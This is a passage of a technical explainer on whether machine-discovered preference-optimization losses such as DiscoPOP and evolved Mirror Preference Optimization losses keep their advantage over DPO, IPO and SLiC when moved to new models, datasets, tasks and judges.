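# Do automatically discovered preference losses transfer to other models, datasets and tasks?

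## Preference losses, automated search and the meaning of transfer

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt and two answers. A person or another model has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. A *loss function* converts the pair into a number that is high when the model's probabilities conflict with the preference and low when they agree with it. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower that number.

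At first people derived these losses by hand. Since 2024 some researchers have instead used a program that tries many formulas and keeps one whose trained model scores well. The result is called a *discovered loss*. A derived loss comes with an argument, good or bad, that isn't about any particular model. At first, the only evidence for a discovered loss is that it did well in the search, which usually covers one model, one dataset and one benchmark. Yet people want to use discovered losses elsewhere. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training tool, already lists one, DiscoPOP, among the options users can choose for their own models and datasets. Whether this helps them depends on how well the loss transfers.

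### From a preference pair to a number

The standard hand-designed loss is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method developers fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began. The *policy*, π, is the model in training. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of its starting point, normally the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The aim is to

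maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer from the policy and r its reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the constant β sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula to show that any policy determines the reward for which it would be the best.

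r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

One more assumption finishes the derivation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another is σ(difference in reward), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels, which is fortunate, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. What remains is β times the *log-ratio difference*:

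ρ = log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

In words, ρ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO minimizes −log σ(βρ), which is the same thing as

log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

Hugging Face illustrates the data format with the prompt "The sky is", a chosen answer "blue" and a rejected answer "green". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives these answers log-probabilities of −2.0 and −3.0, and that the policy partway through training gives them −1.5 and −4.5. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 0.5 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 1.5, so ρ = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0. With β = 0.1, βρ is 0.2 and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.598. At the first step of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so ρ is 0 and the loss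 is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the update, where DPO weights each pair by σ(−βρ), a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the more wrongly the policy ranks the two answers. In the example, the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.45, so the pair still contributes almost as much as it did at the start. With β = 1, the same ρ of 2.0 gives a loss of 0.127 and a weight of 0.12, so the pair has almost stopped contributing even though the policy has moved no farther. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

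However, a low loss does not guarantee a better model. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that DPO depends only on the margin between the two answers. A policy that lowered both log-probabilities, to −2.5 and −5.5, would also have ρ = 2.0 and the same loss, even though "blue" would be less likely than before training. One therefore cannot rank two loss functions by the loss values they reach, and has to train a model with each and look at its answers.

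### A family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that DPO treats each pair as a classification problem, in which the sign of ρ predicts which answer people prefer and the loss penalizes wrong or low-confidence predictions. Nearly any classification loss from statistics can replace the logarithm. The general loss is the average of f(βρ) over the preference pairs, where f is a function of one number. Two other hand-designed losses have this form. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which is zero beyond a fixed margin.

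| Loss | f(βρ) | Slope at βρ = 0.2 | Slope at βρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| IPO | (βρ − 1)² | −1.6 | +4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −1 | 0 |

The slopes matter more than the values because training follows the slope. A negative slope means that the update increases ρ. Early on, all three losses behave similarly. They differ once the policy has separated the two answers well. DPO keeps widening the gap by smaller and smaller amounts, SLiC stops at βρ = 1, and IPO pulls the policy back toward that point. At equal β, IPO and SLiC therefore hold the policy closer to the reference model than DPO does, so β has to be tuned separately for each loss. In a summarization experiment by Tang and colleagues, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. If they had compared the losses at one common β, the results would mostly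 have reflected which losses that β suited.

Papers also define some of these losses differently. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) defines SLiC without a reference model inside the hinge. It compares the policy's own log-probabilities for the two answers and adds a supervised term to keep the policy close to its starting point. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) writes IPO as (βρ − 1/2)², while Tang and colleagues use 1 instead of 1/2. With β = 0.1, Im and Li's version is lowest at ρ = 5 and Tang and colleagues' at ρ = 10, so copying "IPO with β = 0.1" from one codebase to another may change the loss.

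The function f does not have to be a standard one from statistics. It can mix two known losses, bend in the middle, or depend on further quantities such as the separate log-probabilities of the two answers. There are very many possible functions, and people have derived only a handful.

### Search as two loops

An automated search explores that space with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model with a candidate loss and scores the trained model on a benchmark. The outer loop receives the score and proposes another candidate. Every candidate is tested with the same model, preference data, benchmark and hyperparameters (β, the learning rate and other constants that a person fixes before training), which together make up the *search setting*. When the budget runs out, the researchers review the best-scoring formulas and keep one or more.

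Searches differ mainly in how they propose new losses. In one kind, a language model writes each candidate as code. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used this method to find DiscoPOP in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. Their program showed GPT-4 several established losses with their scores and asked for a new one. It ran quick tests to catch invalid code, trained and scored a model with the new loss, and added the result to the prompt for the next round. The other kind uses evolution strategies. A small neural network computes the loss, so its weights define the formula. The program makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, runs the inner loop with each copy, and shifts the weights toward those of the copies that scored well. This takes many inner loops, so it works best with training tasks that need little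 compute.

The language-model method produces code for a formula that a person can read, including any constants that happened to work, while the neural-network method produces a function that a person can plot as a curve and try to interpret. In both cases, the outer loop selects losses using only scores from the search setting. The winning loss may also do well with another model or on another task, but no step of the procedure selects for that.

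### What the scores measure

Most of the relevant scores come from two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. A strong language model grades the answers, commonly out of 10. AlpacaEval gives 805 single instructions to the tested model and a fixed baseline model, and a GPT-4 judge estimates how often the tested model's answer is better. This is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adds a *length-controlled win rate* to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. It uses a regression to separate the effects of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then predicts the win rate with the length effect set to zero.

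Controlling for length can change win rates substantially. Dubois and colleagues raised one GPT-4 model's plain win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. With length control, the win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Zheng and colleagues found related faults in the judge models. They padded 23 answers by rewording a list and repeating it. Of the three judges tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. GPT-4 also changed its verdict on about a third of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers, though they had deliberately made those answers similar. On ordinary comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

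These judges are therefore usable but biased, and a search maximizes whatever they reward. On a benchmark that doesn't correct for length, a loss may win only because it makes answers longer.

### Advantage, and three ways to carry it over

Write S(f, t) for the score of a model trained with loss f in setting t. The *advantage* of a discovered loss f̂ in that setting is

A(t) = S(f̂, t) − max S(h, t)

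where the maximum runs over the hand-designed losses h, each with its β and learning rate tuned in t. A *target setting* is any setting outside the search in which someone tries the finished loss. The loss keeps its advantage there if A(t) is still positive by more than *seed noise*, the variation in final score between training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. In the search setting, with a model of 7 billion parameters, a discovered loss reaches a win rate of 24% and the best tuned hand-designed loss reaches 21%, so the advantage is 3 points. On a model ten times larger, the discovered loss still trains a good model, with a win rate of 38%, but tuned DPO also reaches 38%, so the advantage is zero. The baseline caught up, perhaps because the larger model learns what it can from the pairs under almost any sensible loss.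 If the experimenters had instead reused DPO's β from the small model without retuning it, and DPO had scored 35%, they would have reported the same 3-point advantage as before and wrongly concluded that it transfers.

A target setting can differ from the search setting in model size, model family, preference data, task, hyperparameters and judge. These rarely change one at a time. For example, a new task usually brings new data and often a new judge. New data can also change how the loss behaves if the answers differ in length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to spread ρ over a wider range, and if β stays the same, the pairs fall on a different part of the loss curve. Changing only the judge leaves the trained model unchanged, so if the advantage then disappears, the likely explanation is the preferences of one or both judges.

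"Transfer" can also refer to different ways of using a discovered loss in a new setting. *Frozen transfer* keeps the formula and all its constants as the search left them. It requires the fewest training runs and is closest to what happens when a user selects a loss in a library and keeps the default constants. When it fails, though, the cause is hard to identify. The loss function may have the wrong shape for the new setting, or the shape may be fine and only β wrong, as it would be if someone ran DPO with the best β for IPO. *Retuned transfer* keeps the formula but tunes its constants and the learning rate again in the target setting. This removes much of the ambiguity but requires more training runs, and the comparison with hand-designed losses is fair only if they get as much tuning.

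In *transfer of a principle*, researchers study a discovered loss, form an idea of why it works, and design a new loss by hand from that idea instead of reusing the formula. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) did this in going from simulated control tasks to a language model. If the new loss does well, that supports the idea, but it isn't evidence that the original formula would have worked in the new setting, where nobody tried it. Because the new loss is hand-designed, it also becomes one of the baselines that the next discovered loss has to beat.

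Lu and colleagues take the optimistic view that a search on dialogue can yield a general-purpose loss that also works well on summarization and controlled text generation. The work of Alfano and colleagues fits a more modest view, that the lessons of a search carry over but its formulas may not. A third view is that the search itself should change, either by running anew for each kind of task or by scoring every candidate on many tasks at once. Skeptics reply that losses of this family perform about equally well once β is tuned, as Tang and colleagues found for summarization, and that any remaining ranking depends on model size.

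## The view that a discovered loss works across tasks: DiscoPOP

The optimistic view rests mostly on one loss, DiscoPOP, which Lu and colleagues released in June 2024. They wrote that human experts had developed every state-of-the-art preference optimization algorithm up to then. Researchers had already used automated search to find loss functions for reinforcement learning, but DiscoPOP appears to be the first preference loss found this way. The paper was published in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. In the abstract, Lu and colleagues claim "successful transfer to held-out tasks", meaning tasks that played no part in the search.

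Lu's team set out to find losses that people could use on many kinds of preference data. In earlier projects, language models had written reward functions that each served a single simulated environment. The team accepted that there may be no single loss that is best everywhere, and claimed only that some losses are probably better in general.

It is plausible, even before any test, that a discovered loss works across tasks. A loss of the form f(βρ) takes one number per pair, and nothing in the formula refers to dialogue or to a particular model. People already use DPO on new models without deriving it again. If a curve did well in the search because it wasted less training on mislabeled pairs, it should also help on other preference datasets, since most contain some mislabeled pairs. A short formula with one or two constants can also encode few of the peculiarities of 80 benchmark questions.

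The weak point is the range of ρ, which varies between settings, and only trials can settle how much this matters.

### How the search ran

Lu and colleagues started with a version of Gemma 7B, Google's open 7-billion-parameter model, that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. For each candidate loss, they trained all of the model's weights for two passes through Argilla DPO Mix 7K, which combines pairs from three earlier datasets and keeps only those with a highly rated chosen answer. They kept β at 0.05 and the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both the hand-designed losses and the new ones. They copied the setup from a public recipe, Zephyr 7B Gemma, which had used DPO to reach a state-of-the-art MT-Bench score for a model of that size, so the new losses were compared with a strong baseline.

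Each training run took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, and the resulting model was then scored on MT-Bench. At that rate, training with all of the roughly 100 candidate losses took about 400 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford.

The instructions to GPT-4 gave the value of β, asked for ideas from the literature on classification losses, and allowed extra constants inside the code. The first prompt listed four losses with their scores out of 10: DPO (7.888), SLiC (7.881), IPO (7.840) and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO (7.603), which borrows from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Each reply contained a short rationale, a name and a Python function. If the function failed a quick test, for example by returning one number for the whole batch instead of one per pair, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.

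The paper includes a log of one run. GPT-4 first proposed DPO with a fixed margin, which scored 7.709. It then tried two mixtures of the logistic and hinge losses (7.738 and 7.856), a squared version of DPO (7.601), and an attempt at label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence (6.425). Its rationales weren't always sound. In one, GPT-4 described the 7.738 mixture as slightly better than the baseline, although the baseline had scored 7.888. In another, it gave more weight to pairs near the end of each batch because they supposedly reflected the policy's more recent decisions, but the order of pairs within a batch carries no such information. That loss scored 7.872, which led GPT-4 to try another weighting. The new loss halved the weight of every pair that the policy ranked wrongly and scored 7.941, higher than any of the hand-designed losses.

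This last loss is called Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL). Apart from a constant factor of 0.9, it is DPO with half weight wherever ρ is negative. This is a sensible idea, though it came from a confused one, and both were checked only by their benchmark scores.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been essential. Sakana AI, the company where Lu did the work, reports that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable loss functions, and that it chose GPT-4 to see what a frontier model could do.

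The researchers kept seven of the 100 or so candidates. These seven scored between 7.900 and 7.978 on MT-Bench. DiscoPOP ranked sixth among them with 7.916, and the researchers named it only after the held-out tests.

### The formula

GPT-4's own name for DiscoPOP was "log ratio modulated loss". In the notation used above,

f(βρ) = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ)

where w = σ(βρ/τ) and τ = 0.05.

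The logarithmic term is the logistic loss, which DPO also uses. The other term, exp(−βρ), is the exponential loss, an older loss for classification. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture separately for each pair. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly, ρ is negative, w is close to 0, and the loss is almost exactly DPO. If the policy ranks the pair correctly by a clear margin, w is close to 1 and the loss is mostly exponential. The constant τ determines how abruptly w changes with ρ. At the β used in the search, βρ/τ is simply ρ, so w is nearly 0 at ρ = −4 and nearly 1 at ρ = 4.

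At the first step of training, ρ = 0 and the two losses have equal weight, so the blended loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.847. At ρ = −20, the slope with respect to βρ is −0.73 for both DPO and DiscoPOP. At ρ = 10, it is −0.38 for DPO and −0.61 for DiscoPOP, and at ρ = 20, it is −0.27 for DPO and −0.37 for DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP therefore keeps pushing apart answers that the policy already ranks correctly, more strongly than DPO does.

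Near ρ = 0, the loss rises as ρ grows, even though both of its components fall. This happens because the exponential loss is larger than the logistic loss there (1 against 0.693 at ρ = 0), and the weight shifts toward the exponential term as ρ grows. With β = 0.05, the loss climbs from 0.786 at ρ ≈ −2.4 to 0.878 at ρ ≈ 1.4 before it starts to fall again. Every pair starts training inside this interval, where the update lowers ρ and moves the model toward the rejected answer.

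Lu and colleagues call the loss's shape surprising and suggest that it may help by introducing a curriculum, in which some pairs are learned before others, or by adding randomness. Neither suggestion explains how pairs get past the upper end of the interval. Presumably random variation carries some of them past it, and these then bring others with them, since all the pairs share the same model weights. After training on film reviews, 92.4% of the pairs were above the interval, 6.2% below it and 1.35% inside.

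The researchers also proposed that the dip at the lower end traps noisy or mislabeled pairs, so that the model doesn't learn from them. To check this, they used a sentiment classifier to measure the difference between the two answers in each pair. The difference averaged 0.98 for pairs inside the interval and 3.86 for the whole dataset, so the trapped pairs were the ones whose labels were hardest to justify. However, the average was also low, at 1.14, for pairs below the interval. (The paper's table gives 1.14 for pairs above the interval and 4.09 for those below, but the overall average of 3.86 comes out only if the two values are swapped.) Pairs with similar answers are hard to rank under any loss, and the researchers didn't repeat the analysis on a model trained with DPO, so the result can't show that the dip is responsible.

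DiscoPOP's ranking accuracy fits the loss's odd shape better. Of the four losses whose training curves the paper plots, DiscoPOP was the least accurate at ranking held-out preference pairs, although it beat DPO and SLiC on MT-Bench. Pairs stuck at the dip would lower the accuracy. A search that scored candidates by ranking accuracy, which takes much less compute than a benchmark score, would probably have rejected DiscoPOP.

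### Tests outside the search

For the first held-out test, Lu and colleagues scored the models they had already trained on AlpacaEval 2.0. Answers from the model trained with DiscoPOP beat GPT-4's 13.21% of the time, compared with 11.23% for DPO. Against the starting model, the length-controlled win rates were 65.18% for DiscoPOP and 63.34% for DPO.

For the second test, the researchers trained new models to summarize Reddit posts, starting from the same Gemma 7B model but using preference data of about 8,000 pairs of summaries, a tenth of a larger dataset. They kept β, the learning rate and the constants inside each loss unchanged from the search, so this was frozen transfer. GPT-4 judged the new models' summaries of 694 posts against summaries that people had preferred and against the starting model's summaries.

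| Win rate (%) | DPO | Best other hand-designed | DiscoPOP | PADLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.57 ± 1.00 (KTO) | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.07 ± 1.04 |
| Same, length-controlled | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.73 ± 0.71 (public DPO model) | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 14.89 ± 0.66 |
| AlpacaEval, against starting model | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 78.81 ± 1.25 (KTO) | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 81.10 ± 1.21 |
| Same, length-controlled | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 62.76 ± 0.31 (KTO) | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 64.14 ± 0.28 |
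| Summaries, against human ones | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 85.34 ± 1.18 (KTO) | 87.63 ± 1.10 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| Same, length-controlled | 82.82 | 80.26 (KTO) | 81.88 | 76.13 |
| Summaries, against starting model | 54.38 ± 1.52 | 53.03 ± 1.52 (SLiC) | 53.46 ± 1.52 | 55.34 ± 1.52 |
| Same, length-controlled | 54.64 | 54.11 (SLiC) | 55.10 | 55.64 |

The errors are standard errors over the test prompts and don't include variation across random seeds. The paper reports errors that round to zero for the length-controlled summarization results. The "public DPO model" is the released Zephyr 7B Gemma, which others trained with the same recipe.

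On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP beat DPO on all four measures. Its advantage over the best hand-designed alternative was smaller in the win rates against GPT-4, where it led KTO by 0.64 points without length control and the public DPO model by 0.05 points with it. The advantage was large relative to the standard errors only in the length-controlled win rate against the starting model, where it was 1.84 points.

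The other discovered losses show that a loss can score well in the search and still do poorly on other evaluations. DBAQL, a complicated mixture that depends on how much ρ varies within a batch, had the best MT-Bench score but fell below DPO on all four AlpacaEval measures. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 54.40%, compared with 63.34% for DPO. Only three of the seven losses (DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL) beat DPO on every AlpacaEval measure, even though the trained models were unchanged. AQFL had the highest length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 of any loss, 15.55%, but did worse than DPO on every summarization measure.

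On summarization, DiscoPOP scored slightly below DPO on three of the four measures, by 0.64 to 0.94 points, and 0.46 points above it on the fourth. This is competitive for a loss whose constants were carried over from a search on dialogue, and DiscoPOP was clearly better than SLiC against the human summaries, but it showed no advantage over DPO. PADLL beat DPO on three of the four measures but fell well behind on the length-controlled comparison with human summaries.

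The test may also not have been sensitive enough to show much difference between the losses. None of them scored above 56% against the starting model, where 50% would mean that preference training had made no difference. When training has so little effect on the summaries, a better loss has little room to improve them.

In the last language test, GPT-2 received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The model dates from 2019, is many times smaller than Gemma 7B, and had been fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations. The researchers also measured KL divergence from the reference model, because a policy can usually get a higher reward by moving farther from that model. They trained with nine values of β between 0.01 and 5 and compared the losses by their curves of reward against divergence.

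DiscoPOP achieved higher reward than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model when β was 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. Both losses did worse at 0.5 and 1, though DiscoPOP's reward was generally still higher. DiscoPOP also slightly outperformed SLiC and the two other strong discovered losses at β = 0.05 and 0.1, but training with it failed at the extremes of the β range.

This result is stronger evidence than the model's age might suggest. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the summarization test all used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so a loss could have done well on all three by suiting one family of judges. DiscoPOP still did better when the measure was a sentiment classifier, which is much simpler. This comparison was also fairer to DPO than the others because it tried both losses over the same range of β, although it kept the learning rate fixed.

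### A similar search on images

Before searching for preference losses, Lu and colleagues tried their method on image classification, which takes less compute. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Classifiers normally train on it with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. GPT-4 proposed alternative losses, and the researchers used each one to train ResNet-18, a common image network, for only five epochs (passes through the data). They scored each loss by the trained network's accuracy on validation images.

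GPT-4 first suggested cross-entropy with label smoothing and tuned the amount of smoothing. It then tried a form of squared error, which did better, and combined the two for a further gain. When the researchers withheld the scores, later proposals improved much less, so GPT-4 was using the feedback and not just listing known losses.

The three best losses transferred to other network architectures and to training runs of 100 epochs. The transfer to longer runs is more interesting because the search used five-epoch runs, which could easily have favored losses that learn fast and then stall, but apparently didn't.

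Still, the image study used the same dataset and task in both stages, and accuracy on labeled pictures is a far cleaner score than a GPT-4 grade. Label smoothing and squared error were also already known to work on many networks, so it's less surprising that a mixture of them did too. DiscoPOP has no such record, and its most unusual feature, the interval where the slope has the wrong sign, is new. The image study makes it more credible that a search that uses little compute can find losses that work in longer runs and on other architectures. It doesn't show that a search over preference losses can do the same, and nobody on the DiscoPOP project ran the equivalent test with a larger model.

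### What each test changed

| Setting | Starting model | Preference data | Task | β and learning rate | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Gemma 7B | Argilla DPO Mix 7K | Two-turn dialogue | 0.05; 5 × 10⁻⁷ | GPT-4 grade |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Same | Same | Single-turn dialogue | Same | GPT-4 Turbo comparison |
| Reddit summaries | Same | New | Summarization | Same | GPT-4 comparison |
| Film reviews | GPT-2 (much smaller) | New | Positive continuation | β varied; 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Sentiment classifier |

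AlpacaEval changed only the questions and the way the judge scored the answers. It was a good check on whether the search had merely fitted the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the results were discouraging for most of the seven losses. It involved no new training, so it couldn't test how a loss behaves in training with other models, datasets or tasks.

Of the three tests, only summarization changes the data and task while keeping the model and hyperparameters fixed. It is therefore the most informative for someone with a new dataset and a similar model. It is also the one in which DiscoPOP showed no clear advantage over DPO.

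The film-review test changed nearly everything at once, and DiscoPOP still succeeded over part of the β range. This is the best evidence for the view that a discovered loss works across tasks. But the test used GPT-2, which is much smaller and less capable than Gemma 7B, while people who pick a loss from a library today mostly want to train models that are larger and more capable than Gemma 7B. None of the tests used a larger model, or one of about the same size from another family, such as Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. A user with a modern 70-billion-parameter model would have to extrapolate from two smaller models.

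When Sakana AI announced the work, it described the evidence more generously, saying that DiscoPOP performs well "across numerous benchmarks, datasets, and base models". The table contains two base models, three preference datasets and, counting the search itself, four ways of scoring. Sakana AI also said that DiscoPOP outperforms DPO across several held-out tasks. The results support this for AlpacaEval and the film reviews but not for summarization. The paper's introduction claims more cautiously that on summarization and controlled generation DiscoPOP will "outperform or perform competitively with" existing losses, and the results support that.

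### Later use

The company released the code, the discovered losses and the trained models, and DiscoPOP soon became easy to use through TRL, Hugging Face's training tool. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives recipes for reproducing published methods in TRL, sets β and τ to 0.05 and the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same values used in the search.

However, the recipe differs from the original runs. It uses 64 pairs per GPU, which would make 512 pairs per update on eight GPUs, instead of 128.

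In its list of available losses, Hugging Face also says that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval. This is wrong for the summaries, where DPO did better on three of the four measures. A user who relies on that description would expect the loss to transfer better to new tasks than its discoverers found.

As of December 2026, no paper from outside the original team appears to report a trial of DiscoPOP on Llama, Mistral or Qwen, three of the most widely used families of open models, though someone may have posted a replication in a model card or code repository. The lack of a paper is weak evidence about the loss itself, because people who tried it and saw no improvement over DPO would have had little reason to write one.

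*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside test, but it does not include DiscoPOP or any other discovered loss. It compares DPO and 19 of its variants, including IPO, KTO and a hinge loss, on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. All of them used the same data and optimizer, with five training runs each.

Neither cost nor programming effort can be the main reason for the gap. Li estimated that the whole study, about 240 runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, cost roughly $705, or $3 per run. Adding a loss to Li's published code means writing one function, and switching from DPO to DiscoPOP in TRL means changing one setting.

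## The view that principles transfer and formulas do not

Alfano and colleagues tested discovered losses much further from their original setting than Lu and colleagues did. They evolved losses on a simulated walking robot and then used them to train language models with 7 billion parameters. On the robot, the best of these losses beat every established method. On the language models, some did badly and the rest behaved like an existing hand-designed method. The researchers then used what they had learned from the robot experiments to write a new loss by hand, and it had the highest plain win rates in their language-model tests. If this pattern holds generally, a search is useful for what researchers learn from it about designing losses, and they can discard the formula it finds.

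### Mirror Preference Optimization

The search covered a family of losses called Mirror Preference Optimization, or MPO. Its starting point is the same aim as DPO's, a high reward without much drift from the reference model, but it allows other ways of measuring drift. DPO uses the KL divergence. MPO allows any *Bregman divergence*, which one builds from a convex function h:

D_h(x, y) = h(x) − h(y) − ⟨∇h(y), x − y⟩

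D_h(x, y) is the height of h at x above the tangent to h at y, so it is zero when x and y are equal. It is the KL divergence if h is the sum of p log p over all answers, and the squared distance if h is the sum of p². The choice of h determines how much each change in probability adds to D_h. Suppose a policy lowers one answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 and another's from 0.52 to 0.51. Both changes add the same amount to the squared distance, but the first adds about 32 times as much as the second to the KL divergence.

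Alfano and colleagues then inverted the problem as Rafailov and colleagues had done for DPO, and found that the reward for which a policy is optimal has the form

r = β φ⁻¹(π) − β φ⁻¹(π_ref) + c

where φ⁻¹ is an increasing function that follows from h. The term c cancels, like β log Z(x) in DPO. With φ⁻¹ = log, this is DPO's reward again. DPO passes the difference in reward through log σ, and MPO allows any increasing outer function g in its place. GPT-4 had much the same freedom in the DiscoPOP search.

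MPO has two versions. The two-step version follows supervised fine-tuning and uses the resulting model as the reference, like DPO. The one-step version has no reference model and learns from good answers and comparisons together, by maximizing

ψ(π(chosen)) + λ · g(φ⁻¹(π(chosen)) − φ⁻¹(π(rejected)))

Here ψ rewards imitation of the chosen answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Setting ψ to log, φ⁻¹ to β log and g to log σ gives Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a hand-designed method. Replacing log π with the log-odds, log[π/(1 − π)], in the comparison gives Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), also designed by hand.

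Small neural networks represent the unknown functions. In the first version of the paper, each network has one layer of 126 units, with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions, so its output increases with its input. An increasing g rules out an interval like the one where DiscoPOP pushes the policy toward the rejected answer.

Each generation of the evolution strategy tries 256 perturbed losses, and a search runs for 256 generations. With one agent per loss, a single search trains about 65,000 agents, compared with about 100 models in the DiscoPOP search. At four GPU-hours per training run on Gemma 7B, a search of this size would take about 260,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers used a robot instead of a language model.

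### The three-legged ant

The robot is Ant, a four-legged walker in the physics simulator MuJoCo that earns reward for moving forward. Alfano and colleagues added a heavy penalty for using the fourth leg. They wanted to imitate language-model fine-tuning, where a model already has a skill and has to use it in a particular style. Their original agent earned 6000 on the ordinary task but only 1700 with the penalty. A target agent, trained to walk on three legs, earned 3900.

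The preference data consisted of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, each 1,000 steps long. The starting position plays the part of the prompt and the walks are the two answers. A simulated judge picks the chosen walk at random, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model and favor the walk with more reward. There were three kinds of dataset:

- In the clean data, every pair has one walk from each agent.
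- In the mixed-quality data, the agent behind each walk is random, so about a quarter of the pairs compare two good walks and another quarter compare two bad ones.
- The noisy data are the clean data with some of the labels flipped, 10% or 30% of them in the main comparison.

The final score is the reward that the trained agent earns in the simulator, with no AI judge. Each figure is an average over 25 agents, so its standard error includes seed noise.

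The table compares four established methods with four discovered losses, all from the one-step version. "Fixed g" means the outer function stayed at log σ while the others evolved, and "free g" means it evolved too. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced the method of that name, which has no reference model. The method compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and sets a target margin, γ, between them.

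| Reward | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 2766 ± 89 | 3082 ± 80 | 1519 ± 140 |
| SimPO | 3683 ± 78 | 3117 ± 185 | 2314 ± 752 | −3828 ± 341 |
| CPO | 3450 ± 55 | 2322 ± 208 | 2967 ± 58 | 2000 ± 35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3287 ± 62 | 2344 ± 40 | 2733 ± 45 | 2049 ± 33 |
| Evolved on mixed quality, fixed g | 3206 ± 330 | 3153 ± 274 | 1319 ± 714 | −3967 ± 382 |
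| Evolved on 10% flipped, fixed g | 3789 ± 60 | 3210 ± 60 | 3813 ± 47 | 3279 ± 83 |
| Evolved on mixed quality, free g | 3560 ± 333 | 3627 ± 79 | 3371 ± 410 | 2681 ± 251 |
| Evolved on 30% flipped, free g | 3931 ± 69 | 3244 ± 55 | 3834 ± 82 | 3417 ± 82 |

The comparison puts the discovered losses at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned each established method separately for each dataset but kept each discovered loss's hyperparameters fixed when they transferred it.

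The loss that evolved on mixed-quality data with a fixed g transferred badly to noisy labels. It scored 3153 on its own dataset, about the same as SimPO, but −3967 when 30% of the labels were flipped. DPO scored 1519 with the flipped labels, and the original agent would have scored 1700 without any training. SimPO, which has no imitation term, collapsed in almost the same way. Without imitation, a preference term pushes down the probability of every rejected walk, including good walks with flipped labels, and nothing keeps the agent close to behavior in the data. The discovered loss probably gave imitation too little weight. The paper's text instead describes the losses from noisy data as the ones with a low weight on imitation, but that contradicts both the scores and the researchers' conclusion that imitation protects against noise.

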